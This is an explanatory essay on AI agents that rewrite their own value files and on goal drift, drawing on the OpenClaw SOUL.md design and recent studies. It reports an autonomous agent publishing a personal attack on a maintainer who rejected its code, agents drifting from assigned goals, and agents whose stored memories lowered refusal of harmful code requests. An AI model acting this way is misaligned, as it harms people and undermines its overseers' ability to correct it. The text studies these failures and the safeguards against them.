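OpenClaw, an open-source program for running persistent agents, keeps each agent's description in a file called SOUL.md. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an agent reads this file at the start of every session, and this and a few other text files define its behavior. New agents can start from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which ends with the invitation "This file is yours to evolve." Under the template, an agent should tell its user about any change to the file but doesn't need approval.

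In its guide to SOUL.md, OpenClaw recommends using the file for tone, opinions and bluntness, and keeping operating rules in a separate file. But an agent can just as easily write goals in SOUL.md. Suppose the delivery robot runs on a system like this. After a month of flat batteries, it could add "Charge before long trips, because trips on a low battery often fail." Because that line includes the reason, a later session can ignore the advice when the reason no longer holds. If the robot instead writes only "Always stay charged" beside "Deliver parcels", nothing in the file shows that charging is a means to delivering. A careless summary like this is enough to turn a means into a goal, and the robot may then keep charging after its last customer has cancelled.

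### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, turned it down. The agent replied, "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026), and linked to a blog post it had published, a personal attack on Shambaugh of about 1,100 words.

Shambaugh investigated the attack in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent was publicly active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in, which he takes as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in the middle of the month and called the project a "social experiment".

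The operator's statement, which Shambaugh quotes in a later post on The Shamblog, describes very light supervision. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and usually answered its questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which includes the rules "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator could not say when either rule was added or changed. The agent's own account doesn't settle who wrote the file: "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked up ideas there.

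Some lines look human-written, since the file opens by calling the agent "a scientific programming God" with "Your" for "You're", and the free-speech rule misspells "amendment". Other lines closely match a prompt in OpenClaw's guide, at least in a version from after the incident. Users can paste that prompt into a chat to make the agent rewrite its own SOUL.md to call for strong opinions, short answers and occasional swearing. If the operator used an earlier version of the prompt, the agent edited its own file, but because a person told it to. Neither of the two disputed rules appears in the prompt.

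The current template includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, and another version from OpenClaw has a similar line about asking first, but Rathbun's file has neither. The guide's prompt includes an order to delete every rule that sounds corporate, which could have removed such a line, but no public record shows whether the file ever had one.

Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent. He thinks the operator probably wrote several lines of the file and the agent added others, so self-editing is possible but unproven. Even if the agent wrote "Don't stand down", nobody has shown that it did so because persistence had worked. The line would be an example of promotion only if the agent had found persistence useful for getting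 its code accepted and then made it a rule for every occasion.

### Watching agents revise their values

Experiments can record the edits that are missing from the Rathbun case. In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where an agent dies if it runs out of water. Each agent had a permanent profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and an editable copy. Once an agent had stored enough important memories, it saw both profiles and some of those memories, and decided whether it had changed.

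Over nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, and the largest group, 27, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." These edits look more like self-criticism than turning a useful means into an end. But Ng and colleagues compared only the moral boundaries, so the count wouldn't have included an agent that had listed securing water among its goals.

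The number of edits depended partly on how often agents could make them. In three shorter runs, Ng and colleagues varied how much an agent had to remember before it could revise its profile. One agent in 25 revised its profile at the highest threshold, two at the middle one and five at the lowest. Counting edits can also be misleading. In one run, the agents with ruthless profiles gained a net nine boundaries, but this fell to one when Ng and colleagues merged paraphrases and counted only boundaries that protect others. The study doesn't show whether any agent behaved differently after editing its profile. The prompt may also have encouraged edits by asking agents to compare an old self with a new one.

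In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) measured how written values affect an agent's work. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 5, improved a program over 15 sessions and read a short statement of values at the start of each. One statement favoured bold changes, another favoured conserving proven approaches, a third drew on self-enhancement, and a fourth drew on concern for others. One control group had no statement of values, and another had an irrelevant text of similar length.

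When the values were held fixed, agents given openness values did better overall on six coding tasks than agents given no values, and agents given conservation values did worse. The gap was widest on a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, where all ten openness runs outscored all ten conservation runs. In every openness run the agent switched to a more flexible way of searching for polygons, while in every conservation run it kept building them column by column.

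Liang and colleagues then repeated the polygon task and let the agent edit its values in every session. The table shows average scores for three of the six groups.

| Starting values | Values fixed | Agent may edit values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the best and worst of the six groups shrank by about two-thirds. Editing helped the agents that started with the least useful values and hurt those that started with the most useful ones.

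The statements also grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. This is the closest either experiment comes to promotion, because advice for solving one contest problem ended up in a text meant for general values. Liang and colleagues did not test the same text on a problem where the advice was useless, which is where a harmful promotion would show up. The agent revised its guidance but could not change how the contest measured success.

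### Coding agents that rewrite how they improve

Other coding agents edit the program that runs them. The Gödel machine would accept a rewrite only with a proof, but its recent successors rely on tests. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, repeatedly picks some as parents and has each modify its own code. The designers set the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents cannot change them.

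This design assumes that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at modifying itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that this may not hold for tasks other than coding. It puts the part that produces modifications in the same editable program as the part that performs the task, so a hyperagent can also change how it makes later modifications.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. One, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by the performance of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. The search can therefore favor an agent for what it leads to as well as for what it can do now, a distinction close to that between value and reward.

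All of these systems change an agent's means much more freely than its ends. A hyperagent could rewrite a line about its purpose along with the rest of its program, but its designers would still test it on the task they gave it. As in meta-learning, this outside test limits which revisions survive. An agent that edits its SOUL.md while working for a user usually has no such test.

### When behaviour changes but the written goal does not

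An agent's memories can change what it pursues even if nobody edits its goals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past cases and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. Its safety score had collapsed by round 60. Refunds are sometimes a means to good service, but the agent came to give them even when they served neither the customer's request nor the company.

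To see how common this was, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memories linked a shortcut with success. In one, a medical agent had learned to reassure patients and suggest deep breathing, and it did the same for a patient who had been shot. Agents took the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases, averaged over the models tested, but never did so without the memories. The researchers had written these memories to make the shortcut look good, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents would form such memories by themselves.

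In another experiment, a coding agent built its own memory by summarising strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With these summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the underlying model was the same.

Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules. The coding agent's refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful shortcuts in the 40 cases fell to 51.4%, but this restored only part of the lost safety. The instruction has much the same purpose as keeping the reason beside "charge before long trips".

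Researchers call it *goal drift* when an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal during a long task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term to cases where a temporary subgoal crowds out the overall goal. For example, a research agent may keep searching a topic after it has found what it needs, or an agent assigned to check answers may reject good ones.

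An agent can also drift without adopting a new end. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two such failures. In *commitment drift*, the goal is missing from the text the model later sees. In *binding drift*, the goal is still in the text, but the model loses track of what the goal refers to. A delivery robot with commitment drift would forget that it had a parcel, and one with binding drift would take the parcel to the wrong house.

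Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether agents drop an instrumental goal on time. In their simulated hedge fund, an agent's instrumental goal was to buy low-emission stocks. Once it detected that it had passed a stated threshold, it had to return to maximising profit. Most of the newer models detected this, and most then drifted little, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble following the right goal even when they had identified it.

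The results were worse when a model took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, after a 32-step instrumental phase and ten more steps. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to pure profit-seeking within ten steps. The others usually put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. This behavior is weak evidence that low emissions had become an end, since an agent that valued them for their own sake would probably have put the new money into low-emission stocks too.

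In a simpler test from the same paper, agents have to maximise profit from the start while messages press them to care about the environment. Nearly all the newer models resisted this pressure for 30 steps. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already given in, they also gave in. Inherited drift was much rarer when Menon and colleagues repeated their tests in a simulated emergency room, where agents had fewer choices to make. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

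### Restoring the original file

The obvious way to repair an agent whose written values have gone wrong is to restore the old text. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested how well this works when the agent keeps memories formed after the edit. The original file contained instructions to give careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. Tallam, not the agent, replaced it with a file containing instructions to give concise, decisive answers. The agent then dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to remember. Tallam then restored the original file but left the memories in place.

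A second language model scored the agent's answers to five risky questions, such as whether to deploy an urgent software fix.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with the current file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

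The decisive style had risen by 5 points, and 3.4 of them remained after the repair:

$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0}=0.68.$$

By the same calculation, about 94% of the lost thoroughness stayed lost. The agent now had its original instructions and mostly didn't follow them.

This was a small experiment with one family of models and five questions. The agents' memories also contained real information about what users liked. An agent that remembers its users want quick answers may be right to keep giving them, even after someone restores a file that favours caution. Part of the 68% could therefore come from learning about the users rather than from the edited values.

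Tallam also ran a larger pilot with ten questions and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The memories were 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the test, and a program measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the original agent's answer. With the file restored and the memories kept, the distances were 0.149 for GPT-4o mini and 0.145 for Claude Haiku. With the edited file and no memories, they were 0.153 and 0.130. Restoring the file seems to have achieved almost nothing, but Tallam warns that any extra text in a prompt might shift the answers by a similar amount. The pilot also didn't measure how much two answers from an unchanged agent would differ, because it compared each original answer only with itself.

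### Safeguards and what they miss

Designers can prevent an agent from permanently changing some of its instructions. In the values study, the program that ran the agent restored its safety rules before every session, even in runs where the agent could edit its values. This reliably protects the text, but memories can still influence the agent's behaviour. Tallam's repaired agent had exactly the right text in its file, and its memories would have continued to influence its behaviour even if that file had been locked.

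OpenClaw's template only requires the agent to report its changes. A stricter rule would require a person to approve each edit, as the five-layer proposal described near the start does for an agent's founding mission. The corrigibility transformation could give an agent reason to leave the approval step alone, though not to propose good edits. But approval covers only the changes that someone submits. The customer-service agent never proposed a new goal; it stored a true record of a refund and a high rating, which a reviewer would probably have approved. Tallam expects most trouble to come as individually reasonable updates like this one build up. Approval also requires a person who is paying attention, and Rathbun's operator had told the agent not to ask.

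A log of every version would have shown when "Don't stand down" entered Rathbun's file, and perhaps who put it there. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had publicly asked for exactly this history. Logs of memories are harder to use, because a reader can see what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Tallam gives a rough formula for how much attention each part of an agent needs:

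$$g=\frac{\mu\,c\,(1-r)}{o+\varepsilon}.$$

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest, r is how easily people can undo a change, and o is how easily they can see one. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative numbers, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and the model's weights 0.90. The self-description scores lowest even though it changes most often, because people can read it and restore it. For parts that are harder to read, Tallam recommends regularly giving the agent the same test questions and comparing its answers with a baseline. Those tests would have caught the restored agent's decisive style, which inspecting its file would have missed.

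Rollback works better if it covers the memories as well as the file. A model that keeps nothing between calls then receives the same input as before the edit, so it should behave as it did then, apart from chance variation. If the agent has also trained its own weights, the operator needs a saved copy of those too. But a full rollback deletes everything the agent has learned since the saved date, including what it got right. The delivery robot would forget its new customers' gate codes along with its attachment to the dock. An operator who wants to keep the codes must identify which memories caused the attachment, which gets harder the longer the agent runs. Tallam therefore recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changeable part changes. An agent whose memory changes daily would need a daily review, even if nobody had edited its SOUL.md for months.
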